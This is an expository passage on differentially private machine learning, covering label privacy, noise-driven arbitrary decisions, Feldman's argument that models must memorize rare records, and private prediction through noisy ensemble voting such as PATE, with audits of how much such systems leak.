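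In a small experiment, Ramesh and colleagues tested how often a fact must occur before a private model learns it. They used 30 invented facts and trained GPT-2 for 15 passes over the data. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30 it needed 60 appearances per pass, and at ε = 13 or below it learned none, even with 60. These thresholds won't carry over to VaultGemma, which has learned many facts at ε = 2 because its very large batches reduce the effect of the noise. They are more realistic for someone training on a small dataset.

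### Hiding only the labels

Training can lose much less accuracy if it protects only part of each person's data. In online advertising, for example, the company training the model may already have people's profiles, while only the advertiser knows who bought something. *Antipodes of Label Differential Privacy* (Malek, Mironov and colleagues, 2021) uses this case to explain *label DP*, which protects only the label, in this case whether someone bought something. The two datasets in its definition contain the same people with the same inputs, and differ in one person's label.

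Warner's randomized response can provide this protection. With K possible labels, the hospital keeps the true one with probability e^ε/(e^ε + K − 1) and otherwise picks one of the others at random. At ε = 3, only 17% of the training labels would be correct with 100 possible diagnoses, compared with 69% with ten. Ruling out unlikely diagnoses beforehand therefore helps.

Ghazi and colleagues built this idea into a training method in 2021. Their method splits the data into parts, randomizes the labels of one part and trains a model on it. The model then predicts a shortlist of likely labels for each record in the next part, and randomized response picks one of them. If Jane's symptoms suggest ten of the 100 diagnoses, and the true one is among them, her label is much more likely to stay unchanged. The method randomizes each label only once, so the privacy losses don't accumulate.

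Malek and colleagues' alternative, ALIBI, gives each possible label a number, 1 for the true label and 0 for the rest, and adds Laplace noise to each number. During training, it repeatedly combines these noisy numbers with the model's current predictions to estimate how likely each label is. The estimates improve as the model does, with no further loss of privacy, because the method never uses the true label again.

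The researchers compared the two methods on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs in 100 categories. With ε = 3 and δ = 0 for each label, ALIBI reached 55.0% accuracy and a two-stage version of Ghazi and colleagues' method reached 28.7%. At ε = 8 they reached 74.4% and 74.1%, not far below the 79% of a model trained without privacy.

Malek and colleagues also adapted PATE, an older method in which an ensemble of models votes on labels. In their version, PATE-FM, each model in the ensemble trains on all the images but only a share of the labels. The models then vote on a limited number of images, noise is added to the vote counts, and a final model learns from the winning labels and the unlabelled images. Malek and colleagues compared PATE-FM with ALIBI at similar levels of accuracy. CIFAR-10 has only ten categories, and all the ε values are for one label.

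| Images | Method | Accuracy | Guaranteed ε | δ | ε estimated from an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PATE-FM | 93.7% | 1.6 | 10⁻⁵ | 0–0.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | ALIBI | 94.0% | 8.0 | 0 | 2.9–4.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | PATE-FM | 69.9% | 715 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.4–1.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | ALIBI | 71.4% | 6.3 | 0 | 2.8–3.5 |

For the last column, the researchers gave 1,000 training images wrong labels and tested how well an attacker could guess which wrong label each image had. By this measure PATE-FM leaked less than ALIBI on both sets of images, although its guarantee on CIFAR-100 is worthless. A stronger attack might reveal more leakage, so a hospital that needs a guarantee would have to choose ALIBI in a case like CIFAR-100. PATE-FM also took 1,000 to 1,500 times as much computing.

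None of these methods protects Jane's symptoms, because the guarantee compares two datasets that both contain them. Training uses the symptoms exactly as the hospital recorded them, and nothing limits how much they influence the weights.

Even the label may be easy to work out from the inputs, as it is for a photograph of a cat. Malek and colleagues used photographs because photographs are a standard test, but they think label DP is mainly suited to outcomes that the inputs leave uncertain, such as whether someone will buy a product.

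### Decisions that depend on the noise

Average accuracy misses another cost of private training. If the hospital trained its model again on the same records with the same ε, the new noise would produce different weights, and some patients would get a different diagnosis. Kulynych, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrary Decisions are a Hidden Cost of Differentially Private Training*, measured how often this happens. For a yes-or-no decision, if a share p of the retrained models says yes, they define the disagreement as

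μ = 4p(1 − p).

It is 0 if all the models agree and 1 if they split evenly.

The experiments used 5,000 logistic regression models for each value of ε, trained on several medical and financial datasets with δ = 0 and each person's record as the protected unit. The noise went into the function that training minimizes instead of into each training step. Without noise, this kind of training has a single best solution, so the disagreement between models came entirely from the privacy protection.

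One case was a 56-year-old patient whose breast tumour was labelled malignant in the data. At ε = 2.5, the disagreement was about 0.55, which means roughly 84% of the models classified the tumour correctly. At ε = 0.5, 58% classified it as malignant and 42% as benign, so the patient's diagnosis would have depended mostly on which random numbers the computer drew.

Average disagreement varied widely between datasets. It reached 0.90 at ε = 0.5 for models predicting which contraceptive method people would choose, but those models were barely better than guessing, so disagreement was expected. Kulynych and colleagues also used artificial data, which let them measure accuracy precisely. Disagreement there reached 0.8 for some cases, even among models within about one percentage point of the best possible accuracy. Improving a private model's average accuracy therefore won't necessarily make its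 individual decisions stable.

The problem also affects more complex models. Among 50 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 with DP-SGD, at ε = 2.22 and δ = 10⁻⁵ per image, average disagreement was only 0.11, but it was at least 0.81 for the worst 5% of images. Disagreement can also differ between groups of people. In the contraception data, predictions for people under 30 depended more on the noise than predictions for those between 30 and 40.

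This makes decisions hard to justify to the people they affect. A patient who asks why the model called a tumour benign could learn that an equally private model, trained on the same data, would have called it malignant. Asking again wouldn't help, because the trained model always gives the same answer. That also weakens the argument that a random decision is at least a fair lottery. A fair lottery would need a new draw for each person, which happens when the predictions themselves are randomized.

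Some philosophers see an advantage in disagreement between models, since a person rejected by one lender might get a loan from another. Kulynych and colleagues reply that this helps little in medicine, where patients need a consistent diagnosis.

The hospital can't simply train several models and keep the one that is most accurate on private records, because that choice breaks the original privacy guarantee. It could warn doctors about cases where the models often disagree, but those warnings would also depend on the records and could leak information about them. Kulynych and colleagues left open how to give such warnings privately.

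For now, they recommend measuring disagreement before using a private model for important decisions. Training 5,000 models is enough to estimate the disagreement for one case to within 0.08, with 95% confidence, and covering many more cases takes only modestly more models. Training that many is practical for a logistic regression on a few hundred patients, but it would take far too much computation for VaultGemma, since Google used 2,048 chips to train it once.

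## Must a model memorize in order to generalize?

Private training lowers accuracy, and VaultGemma's largest loss was on factual knowledge. Better methods may recover some of this. But Feldman (2019) argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that part of the loss is unavoidable, because on many kinds of data a model must memorize individual training records to reach its best accuracy on new cases.

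His definition of memorization covers only labels. Take a training procedure A, a dataset S, and a record i with inputs x_i and label y_i. If h is the trained model,

mem(A, S, i) = Pr[h(x_i) = y_i, trained on S] − Pr[h(x_i) = y_i, trained on S without record i].

The probabilities come from randomness in training, such as random starting weights. Suppose the hospital trains many models on all its records, and 95% of the models give Jane's recorded diagnosis when shown her symptoms. If only 10% of models trained without her record do so, the memorization of her label is 0.85. A typical case of flu would score close to 0, since a model can learn to diagnose it correctly from other flu patients' records.

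Memorization averaged over all records is almost exactly the model's overfitting gap. A network that scores 100% on its training images and 70% on new ones therefore has an average memorization of about 0.3. Gaps above 20 points are common in image classification, and the networks fit even mislabelled images. Earlier theories could explain why this might be harmless, but not why the most accurate models memorized so much.

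### The value of a single record

Feldman's explanation depends on data having a long tail, meaning that a large share of the cases belong to individually rare types. Photographs of birds, for example, show many species from many angles, and some combinations appear only once.

Suppose the hospital's model chooses among ten diagnoses, and 80% of patients have a common pattern of symptoms. Another 10% have one of 1,000 uncommon patterns, each of which occurs in one patient in 10,000. The remaining 10% have patterns so odd that the hospital will never see the same one twice. Among 10,000 training records, about 368 of the uncommon patterns and about 1,000 odd ones will appear exactly once. The training data then contains about 1,368 patterns with a single record each, and nothing in it shows which 368 are likely to come up again.

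A model that memorizes all 1,368 diagnoses will be right about future patients with those 368 patterns, who make up 3.68% of all patients. A model that ignores single records has to guess and is right about only one in ten of these patients, which lowers its overall accuracy by 3.3 percentage points. Memorizing the other 1,000 diagnoses is useless, but the model can't skip them unless it can distinguish them from the 368.

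In general, the expected cost of getting one such record wrong is

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)^(n−1)] / E[α(1 − α)^(n−1)],

where n is the number of records and α is the frequency of a pattern picked at random. This is the average frequency of a pattern that has appeared exactly once. In the example it is about 0.27/n. Feldman also calculates the cost for a Zipf distribution, in which the second most common pattern is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. With 50,000 patterns, 50,000 records and ten labels, about 17% of the records are the only one of their kind. The best possible error rate is about 15%, and a model that doesn't fit those records does about seven points worse.

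The same reasoning explains why it can help to memorize wrong labels. If Jane's record is the only one with her pattern, its diagnosis is still the best available guess, even if a few such diagnoses are mistakes. But if fifty patients with the same pattern have a different diagnosis, the model should ignore hers.

The argument depends on enough of the data coming from patterns with a frequency of around 1/n. Feldman shows that if every pattern is much more common or much rarer than that, memorizing single records gains almost nothing. The argument also depends on the labels being hard to predict from the other records. For example, a model doesn't need to memorize an unusual set of symptoms if it closely resembles a common set with the same diagnosis.

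### What privacy rules out

Differential privacy limits memorization directly. If models trained without Jane's record give her diagnosis 10% of the time, adding her record can raise this to at most e^ε × 10% + δ, or about 27% when ε = 1 and δ is negligible. In the example, a private model would be at least 2.7 percentage points less accurate than one that memorizes everything. Feldman proves that this kind of limit also holds for label DP, which protects only the labels.

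The limit rises quickly, though, with ε and with the number of records that share a pattern. Two such records have a combined privacy loss of 2ε, which raises the limit from 27% to 74%. With one record and ε = 3, the limit is about 96%. So Feldman's argument can't explain why private models with much larger values of ε also do badly on rare cases.

DP-SGD, a differentially private training method, probably makes models less accurate on atypical examples because it interferes with memorization. *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) analyses DP-SGD on a small neural network, using a mathematical model of the data in which each example has a strong feature that its whole class shares and a fainter pattern that varies from example to example. The network can recognize typical examples by the shared feature,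 but needs to memorize faint patterns to get atypical ones right. DP-SGD's clipping shrinks each step towards memorizing a pattern, and its added noise distorts what the network has memorized.

They derived an upper limit on the error for all examples and another for atypical ones, and the limit for atypical examples rises faster as the noise increases. The actual errors need not follow the same pattern, so the experiments matter more. On artificial data with almost no shared feature, ordinary training could still reach high accuracy by memorizing, while private training could not. On handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, ordinary models were about equally accurate on typical and atypical images, but private models with ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵ were much less accurate on the atypical ones. The researchers counted an image as atypical if it added a lot to the variation within its class, which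 is only a rough substitute for belonging to a rare group.

Differential privacy guarantees generalization in the sense that accuracy on the training data stays close to accuracy on new data. This follows from Feldman's definition of memorization, because differential privacy limits each record's memorization to at most e^ε − 1 + δ, and the average memorization is the gap between the two accuracies. With ε = 0.1, the gap is at most about 10.5 percentage points.

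But a model with a small gap between its accuracy on training data and its accuracy on new data can still make many errors. A model that ignores its training data and guesses at random has no gap. Feldman cites private models with very small gaps that identified 82.7% of the digits in photographs of house numbers, while the same models trained without privacy identified 92.8%. On the easier task of reading handwritten digits, the figures were 98% and 99.2%. Privacy brings a model's accuracy on its training data closer to its accuracy on new data, but it can lower both.

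### Removing the memorized images

Feldman's theory is about imaginary data with known frequencies. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested it on real images. They trained thousands of networks, each on a random 70% of the images, and for each image compared the networks that had trained on it with those that hadn't. Applying the definition directly would have meant retraining many times without each image in turn, which takes millions of training runs for 50,000 images. They also used the same networks to measure each training image's *influence* on a test image, meaning how much its presence in training raised the chance of getting the test image right.

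In ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, about 32% of the training images had a memorization score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with about 2.6 points for removing the same number of randomly chosen images.

So the memorized images were more useful than average, even though some were mislabelled or unrecognizable. Still, 3.4 points is a modest loss for removing a third of the data, and some of that loss may not be due to memorization, because a network also learns general features from the images whose labels it memorizes.

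The influence scores test the theory more directly. In CIFAR-100, Feldman and Zhang found 1,015 pairs in which a memorized training image raised accuracy on a test image of the same class by at least 15 points. The pairs involved 888 of the 10,000 test images, and for 774 of these, only one training image had such a large effect. Removing the training images in these pairs, at most 2% of the data, reduced accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%. Nearly all the loss came from the 888 test images, where accuracy fell from 72.1% to 45.4%.

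The researchers had picked those 888 images for being easily influenced, so a large drop on them was expected. The overall drop of 2.5 points is more informative, because it came from removing so little data. It partly reflects a flaw in CIFAR-100, which contains many near-duplicates. Pairs with an influence above 0.4 were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, and recognizing a second photograph of the same object is weak evidence of being able to recognize new objects. But more than 80% of the pairs had an influence below 0.4, and most of those showed similar-looking things from different sources. In ImageNet, the pairs involved 2.9% of the test images.

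### Storing details that don't matter

Memorizing Jane's whole record threatens her more than memorizing only her diagnosis. In *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020) showed that some tasks require a model to store almost everything in a record, including details irrelevant to the task.

In one of their tasks, roughly described, each record has 1,000 yes-or-no items. A rare disease fixes 100 of them, and the other 900 are coin flips. The hospital has one record for each of many such diseases, and must decide which disease a new patient has. Two patients with the same disease agree on about 550 items, and two with different diseases agree on about 500, give or take 16, so counting agreements is a workable way to identify the disease.

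But one record doesn't show which 100 items matter, so the model has to keep every item. If it kept only half, the expected agreements would be 275 and 250, give or take 11, and it would confuse patients more often. Each comparison is another chance of a false match, so with many diseases, even small losses of information cause mistakes.

Brown and colleagues measure memorization as I(X; M | P), the information that the model M gives about the dataset X to someone who already knows the distribution P that the data came from. This measure excludes general patterns, since P already includes them. They prove that for n records of d bits each, any model close to the best possible accuracy must contain an amount of this information proportional to nd, regardless of the training method or type of model.

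The proof alone doesn't show that an attacker could extract the information. But in an experiment with artificial data, the researchers trained simple classifiers on this kind of task and attacked them using only queries. They recovered an average of more than 97% of the bits in records that were the only example of their group.

The tasks are artificial in one important way, since knowing about one group tells the model nothing about the others. Brown and colleagues think weaker versions of the result would hold without this assumption. If they are right, the loss from privacy is awkward because the records a model most needs to memorize, unique ones from small groups, are also the ones most likely to be sensitive.

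### Needing less memorization

More data can solve the problem for any one group. If the hospital had ten patients with the same rare disease, all ten would agree on the 100 items that matter and on only about two of the others by chance. The model could then discard the items on which the patients differ.

Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025), in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, worked out how fast the need for memorization falls as records are added. For tasks like this one, the amount that a model must store beyond general patterns is proportional to d/2^(2n), ignoring logarithmic factors, where n is now the number of records from the group, so it almost disappears after a few records. When every item is weakly related to the group and none is decisive, the amount falls only as d/n, at least until n reaches about √d. With 10,000 items per record,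 ten patients would cut the necessary memorization to about a tenth, and 100 patients to about a hundredth. Simple algorithms come close to these limits, but no algorithm can go below them without losing accuracy.

However, whether a model must memorize depends on the number of records per group, and a bigger dataset usually contains more rare groups. A hospital that merges its records with another's will have more patients with each condition already in its records, but also new conditions with one patient each.

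Better features could also help. Feldman notes that the groups in his theory depend on how a model represents its data. A network whose features capture what two unusual X-rays have in common may need to train on only one of them to classify the other correctly, or on neither if it has trained on enough ordinary X-rays. Pretraining on public data could provide such features without using any patient's record. But it can't provide facts that exist only in private records, which may be why GPT-J gained so little from private fine-tuning on new Wikipedia articles.

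In one experiment, Feldman and Zhang trained a network on all of CIFAR-100, froze its features, and retrained only the last layer on random samples. The number of images with a memorization score above 0.25 fell from 18,099 to 38. Feldman and Zhang conclude that the memorization had already happened in the features, which came from training on every image, including those left out when retraining the last layer. The drop therefore doesn't show that good features make memorization unnecessary. If a hospital trained its features on patient records without privacy protection and then protected only the last layer, most of the memorization would remain.

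Some researchers doubt that memorization is necessary. In a 2017 experiment, Arpit and colleagues used standard techniques against overfitting to make networks worse at fitting random labels, with little effect on their accuracy with true labels. They took this as evidence that learning doesn't require memorization. Feldman replies that with nearly all of these techniques, the networks still fitted the true training labels almost perfectly while scoring at most 78% on new images, so they were still memorizing a lot. Only two techniques reduced the fit to true labels, to around 97%, and these were also the ones where worse memorization of random labels went with worse test accuracy.

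In some simpler models, hiding individual details improves accuracy. *Anonymous Learning via Look-Alike Clustering* (Javanmard and Mirrokni, 2023) studies linear regression after replacing each person's sensitive measurements with the average for a group of similar people. Suppose the hospital has 1,000 patients with 800 measurements each, and half of the measurements are sensitive. Ordinary regression must estimate so many coefficients that its expected squared error on new patients is about five times the unavoidable noise. If the sensitive measurements explain half as much variation as the noise causes, and the group averages explain none, replacing them reduces the error to about 2.5 times the noise. If the sensitive measurements explain more than twice as much variation as the noise causes, and the group averages still explain none, replacing them makes predictions worse.

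This shows that a privacy measure can improve a badly fitted model. It doesn't refute Feldman, because the original regression used the details it had poorly. Group averages also don't provide differential privacy.

### Do language models need to memorize?

Most of this evidence comes from classifiers. Feldman and colleagues argue that it should apply to language models too, because choosing the next token is a kind of classification. Similar contexts tend to have similar continuations, and many kinds of context are rare.

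Brown and colleagues built a simplified version of this task. Each group has its own random string of bits, the training data include the beginning of that string, and the model must predict the next bit from any point. The model has to store nearly all the bits because it might need any of them. When the data contain no errors and each group has one record, a model within one percentage point of the best possible accuracy must retain at least 86% of the information in its training records. A phone number is similar because no general rule predicts the next digit, whereas grammar and common knowledge make many of the words in most sentences predictable.

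In *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, Zheng and Jiang (2022) repeated the removal experiment with text. They fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, on three classification tasks and estimated each record's memorization from how the model would change if that record counted slightly less. The most memorized film reviews tended to be mixed. In the most memorized tenth of the negative reviews, about 36% of phrases were positive, compared with 23% in negative reviews overall. Removing the most memorized 30% of the reviews lowered accuracy by 1.44 percentage points, compared with 0.70 for random removal. The other two tasks showed the same pattern.

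These effects are small, but they occurred in a model already pretrained on general text, so pretraining didn't make memorization useless. The experiment still involved choosing between labels, so it doesn't show how much a model that writes text would lose without memorization.

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measures memorization in models that generate text. It counts how many fewer bits are needed to compress a text with the trained model than with a reference model that represents general knowledge of the language. If the reference model gives a sentence a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and the trained model gives it 2⁻⁷⁰, the trained model has memorized 30 bits of it.

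One experiment measured the most a model can memorize by training models with up to 20 million weights on random tokens, which contain nothing general to learn. Storage levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight, however much data the models were given. Doubling the number of bits used to represent each weight raised storage only from about 3.5 to 3.8 bits per weight.

When trained on real text, the models memorized less per sequence as the dataset grew. With a large enough dataset and no duplicates, they reproduced training text no more often than text they had never seen. If larger models also store 3.6 bits per weight, one with a billion weights can store 3.6 billion bits. Spread evenly over the 13 trillion tokens used to train VaultGemma, that would be less than a third of a bit per 1,024-token sequence.

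However, a model doesn't have to spread its memory evenly. It could store nothing about most sequences and a great deal about a few, particularly those that occur many times. An average this low is reassuring about a typical document, but the most exposed one could still be largely memorized.

The limit also doesn't show that memorization is unnecessary. In Brown and colleagues' tasks, the best possible accuracy requires storage that grows with the dataset. A model too small to store that much must lose accuracy on rare cases even without privacy protection. Privacy protection may therefore reduce a large language model's accuracy only slightly on text that follows general patterns and much more on rare facts. VaultGemma's results fit this, since it lost a lot of accuracy on trivia and little on everyday social situations.

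### Who bears the loss

If a hospital's model doesn't memorize one patient's diagnosis, the next patient with the same rare symptoms is the most likely to suffer. Such patients make up a larger share of small groups, because fewer of these groups' conditions appear in the data often enough for the model to learn them without memorization.

Feldman calculated the effect for groups whose patterns follow a Zipf distribution, with ten possible labels. He assumed that no label's memorization could exceed 0.5, the limit under label privacy at ε = ln 6, or about 1.8.

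| Records from the group | Patterns in the group | Best possible error | Extra error from limited memorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 5,000 | 1.8% | 1.5 points |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 11.3% | 3.5 points |
| 50,000 | 25,000 | 10.7% | 3.1 points |

Suppose a sixth of a hospital's 60,000 patients belong to a minority whose medical conditions are as varied as the majority's but different from them. The first two rows then describe the majority and the minority. Limiting memorization lowers the minority's accuracy by more than twice as much as the majority's, and the minority's error rate was already six times as high. The third row shows that a group as large as the majority can also lose more accuracy because its cases are more varied.

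These calculations use a simplified model, and real groups share many conditions, which would narrow the difference. Feldman notes that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov observed unequal losses in experiments with private training, and that other researchers found the same when they compressed models to save memory. Zhang and colleagues' image experiments suggest a similar pattern, though they compared typical and atypical images rather than groups of people.

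Feldman suggests that developers could balance the losses by giving some groups a larger ε. The hospital would then give its weakest privacy guarantee to the minority patients, whose records are more likely to be unique.

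## Can the model be left alone and only its predictions randomized?

If a model must memorize rare records to get rare cases right, the hospital could let it memorize them, keep the weights secret and randomize only the answers. *Privacy-preserving Prediction* (Dwork and Feldman, 2018) defines the privacy guarantee for such a system, which it calls a *private prediction interface*. A user may choose each query after seeing the earlier answers. The whole series of answers must be differentially private with respect to the training records, however the user chooses the queries.

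Feldman's limit on memorization still applies when only the predictions are randomized. The model can memorize Jane's diagnosis, but its answer for another patient with the same rare symptoms can depend on Jane's record only as much as ε allows, just as with private training. Any advantage over private training has to come from cases that several records support.

### Putting the diagnosis to a vote

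Dwork and Feldman's basic method works with any kind of model. The hospital divides its 10,000 records at random into 100 parts and trains an ordinary model on each. For every query, these 100 ensemble members vote. Jane's record is in only one part, so it can change only one vote. But one vote can decide a close contest, so the hospital makes the result partly random. With n₁ votes for pneumonia and n₂ for bronchitis, the interface answers "pneumonia" with probability

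1 / (1 + e^(−ε(n₁ − n₂)/2)).

This is the exponential mechanism with the vote counts as scores. Adding random noise to each count and announcing the label with the highest noisy count has a similar effect.

Suppose ε is 0.1. If 95 members vote for pneumonia and 5 for bronchitis, the interface returns "bronchitis" 1.1% of the time. If the vote is 52 to 48, it returns "bronchitis" 45% of the time. That is close to a coin flip, but such a narrow vote is weak evidence for pneumonia anyway.

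More members can produce wider gaps, which withstand more noise, but each member then has fewer records to learn from. To keep the error rate below 5% at ε = 0.1, Dwork and Feldman's proof uses 263 members, each with an error rate of at most 1.25%. If the hospital split its records that many ways, each member would learn from 38 patients.

### How much data one answer takes

Dwork and Feldman's theorems depend on how flexible the model is, as measured by its *VC dimension*, the largest number of cases that a family of rules can label in every possible way. For example, rules of the form "ill if the blood value is at least *a*" have a VC dimension of 1. The cutoff *a* can be chosen to label a single patient either ill or healthy, but with two patients, no cutoff labels the one with the lower value ill and the other healthy.

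Suppose some rule in a family of VC dimension d labels every case correctly. Without privacy, about d/α records are enough to learn a rule with error rate α. Splitting and voting needs about d/(εα) records for a single private answer, ignoring logarithmic factors, so ε = 0.1 requires about ten times as much data.

No other method can do much better. To prove this, Dwork and Feldman consider a type of case that appears k times in the data. Ignoring δ, reversing all k labels can change the probability of an answer by a factor of at most e^(kε). If k is much smaller than 1/ε, the interface must give each answer with nearly the same probability whichever label is correct.

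Training a private model can take far more data. With δ = 0, it takes about R/(εα) records, where R, the representation dimension, is another measure of the rules' complexity. R can exceed d by a factor of roughly the logarithm of the number of possible inputs. For rules that compare a weighted sum of p measurements with a cutoff, d is about p, while R grows with p² and with the logarithm of the number of values each measurement can take.

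The gap is widest for the blood-test rules. The more values the test can take, the more records private training needs, and if there are infinitely many values, no amount of data is enough. Dwork and Feldman found a way to make private predictions with

12 ln(2/α)/(αε)

records, however many values there are. It sorts the training patients by blood value and starts with a 50% probability of answering "ill". It then goes through the patients whose values are lower than the new patient's, raising the probability by a factor of about e^ε for each ill patient and lowering it by the same factor for each healthy one. The probability always stays between α and 1 − α. With α = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, about 8,900 records guarantee an expected error rate of at most 5.5%, provided that some cutoff is always right.

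Real diagnoses contain mistakes, and ensemble members that learn from noisy labels may disagree about most patients. To get within α of the best rule's error rate in this setting, the general method averages the votes of about 1/(εα) members, each trained on about d/α² records, for a total of about d/(εα³). With the same α and ε, that is around 80,000d records, while the proven minimum is around 600d. Private training needs about d/α² + R/(εα) records, so it can need much less data than voting when R is close to d. The blood-test method avoids most of the extra data that voting needs, but Dwork and Feldman left open whether every family of rules has a similar method.

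### Lower charges when the members agree

Papernot, Abadi and colleagues (2016), in *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data*, had already tested noisy voting in PATE. They trained 250 models, each on a separate part of a dataset, added Laplace noise with b = 20 to each label's vote count, and output the label with the highest result. Even with the noise, the vote was right more often than the average model, at 93.2% versus 83.9% on handwritten digits and 87.8% versus 83.2% on photographs of house numbers.

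PATE also uses less of the privacy budget when the members agree. In the 95-to-5 example, changing one vote lowers the probability of the answer "pneumonia" only from 98.9% to 98.8%, so that answer reveals almost nothing about any record. The answer "bronchitis" would reveal more, but PATE rarely gives it. For 100 answers about handwritten digits, worst-case accounting gives an ε of 5.80, while accounting based on the actual votes gives 2.04. For 1,000 answers about house numbers, ε falls from about 26 to 8.19.

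These lower figures depend on the private records, so publishing them could leak information. In *Scalable Private Learning with PATE* (2018), Papernot, Song and colleagues solved this by adding noise to the published ε, which increased it by less than half.

They also improved the voting. Their system adds noise to the highest count and checks whether the result reaches a threshold, which they suggest setting at 60% to 80% of the members. If it does, the system adds fresh, usually smaller noise to all the counts and outputs the winner. Otherwise, it gives no answer. With 100 members, a threshold of 70 and noise with a standard deviation of 15, a 95-to-5 vote would pass the check 95% of the time and a 52-to-48 vote 12% of the time. Every check uses some of the budget, even if it fails, but most close votes no longer use the full amount needed to produce an answer.

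On house numbers, the new system answered 3,098 queries at an ε of 4.96, while the old one had answered 1,000 at an ε of 8.19. On a task with 150 kinds of printed symbol, the new system answered 10,762 of about 12,000 queries at an ε of 2.03. That task required 5,000 members and 65 million training images, far more data than a hospital would have.

Refusals do little harm when the purpose is to label images for training, because another image can be used instead. But a doctor needs a prediction for a particular patient, and patients with unusual conditions are likely to be among those for whom the vote is split.

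### Running out of answers

Every answer uses some of the budget, so the interface must eventually stop answering or add so much noise that its answers become useless. The table shows what happens to the 95-to-5 vote if the hospital sets a total ε of 1 and divides it equally. The first row adds up the losses with δ = 0, and the others use Dwork and Roth's tighter bound with δ = 10⁻⁵.

| Answers promised | ε per answer | Chance that the minority diagnosis wins |
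|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 1.1% |
| 100 | 0.02 | 29% |
| 10,000 | 0.002 | 48% |

The privacy budget lasts longer with PATE, which uses less of it, and with more data. According to *Private Truly-Everlasting Robust-Prediction* (2024), methods of this kind need about d√m records for m answers, so doubling the number of records allows four times as many answers. In *Privately Answering Classification Queries in the Agnostic PAC Model*, Nandi and Bassily (2019) studied long series of queries with noisy labels, building on a technique that saves budget when the vote is clear. None of these methods allows unlimited answers.

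PATE is designed to use the ensemble only to label a fixed number of examples. A student model is trained on those labels and answers all public queries. Its answers use up no more of the privacy budget, and its weights can be public. A student trained on about 9,000 digit images, only 100 of them with noisy labels, reached 98.0% accuracy, about one percentage point below ordinary training. To train a student, the hospital would need unlabelled patient cases that are not themselves private, which may be hard to find. A rival with such cases could also train a student on the interface's answers, so noisy voting doesn't prevent the rival from copying the hospital's skill.

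In *The Trade-Offs of Private Prediction*, van der Maaten and Hannun (2020) tested whether randomizing predictions is worthwhile. They compared two ways of doing so, Dwork and Feldman's voting and adding noise to a model's logits, with three forms of private training: adding noise to the finished weights, adding noise to the function that training minimizes, and DP-SGD.

For simple linear models trained on handwritten digits, with ε = 1 and δ = 0, voting among 256 members was the best method for a small number of answers. Beyond about 80 answers, adding noise to the training function gave better accuracy. With δ = 10⁻⁵, two of the private training methods did at least as well as voting, regardless of the number of answers. Adding noise to the logits did badly throughout.

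Voting did worse on CIFAR-10 photographs, where the researchers used a neural network and 16 members. At ε = 1, DP-SGD was more accurate beyond about five answers. Voting did better when the data owner wanted only a few answers and accepted a larger ε. But even at ε = 5, the better method was at least 30% less accurate than the ordinary network, which was right 86.6% of the time.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to voting because van der Maaten and Hannun assumed the worst-case privacy loss for every answer. They point out that accounting like PATE's might narrow the gap. But they also ignored the privacy loss from choosing the best settings, and the crossover came at five answers, far below the thousands of queries a hospital might expect. For such a hospital, their results favour private training.

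### How much attackers can find out

The worst-case accounting may overstate what the answers leak. *Auditing Private Prediction* (Chadha, Jagielski and colleagues, 2024) measured the actual leakage by attacking PATE and three related systems. An attack that can tell two datasets apart proves a lower bound on how much a system leaks, while the mathematical guarantee is an upper bound.

They considered three attackers, each trying to tell whether the training data contained a particular record:

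- The first looks for an ordinary record and sends the same well-chosen query over and over.
- The second also repeats a query, but has planted a harmful record in the data, such as an image with the wrong label.
- The third has planted a record but can only send the kinds of queries that ordinary users send.

The systems had 200 to 250 members, and the PATE tests covered 1,000 queries. Measuring such small leaks takes about 100 million trials per query. Since nobody could retrain the ensemble that many times, the researchers estimated how often members vote for each label and simulated the votes. The PATE results therefore depend partly on how realistic the simulation is.

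PATE leaked the least. It splits the data at random, so the attacker can't predict which other records the affected member will train on, and one record often doesn't change that member's vote. The planted record leaked more than the ordinary one when the attacker could repeat a query. Leakage was negligible with ordinary queries.

PromptPATE leaked nearly the maximum possible amount under repeated queries, and a significant amount even when the queries were ordinary. Each of its members is the same language model with a different private example in its prompt, so a single record can control a member's vote. A planted instruction such as "always answer 1" changes that vote on every query. Leakage therefore depends heavily on the size of each member's private dataset, although the formula for the noisy vote doesn't include it.

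Repeating a query was the most damaging strategy against all of these systems. The hospital could save its first answer and return it every time, as Chadha and colleagues suggest. But that would not necessarily stop someone who changes the query slightly, which is how attackers got fresh noise from Diffix.

The audit also found that PATE's accounting overstates the leakage for the votes the researchers examined, even though it counts less leakage when the votes agree. A tighter analysis might therefore allow more answers within the same privacy budget. It is uncertain how many more, because the low leakage in these tests could also mean that the attacks were weak. The researchers tried to design planted records that would influence many ordinary queries to PATE, but found none that worked better than a record with a simple wrong label.

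### Learning from the queries

Even with better accounting, an interface can't give unlimited answers without running into the limits on private training again. Naor, Nissim and colleagues (2023) prove in *Private Everlasting Prediction* that if an interface can answer an endless series of queries from its training records alone, then the same number of records is enough to train a private model. Roughly, someone could fit a model to enough of the answers, and the model would be private because it used only private answers. Private training is impossible for blood tests with infinitely many values, so endless prediction from the training records alone is impossible for them too.

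Naor and colleagues get around this by treating the queries as new data. Suppose a family of rules has d = 10 and a hospital has 1,000 labelled records. If we ignore constants and logarithmic factors, 100 members trained on ten records each can answer about 100², or 10,000, queries. The hospital then relabels those 10,000 cases so that they all fit a single rule and uses them to train 1,000 new members, which can answer about a million queries, and so on. The starting dataset must have more than about d² records, or the supply of data won't grow each round.

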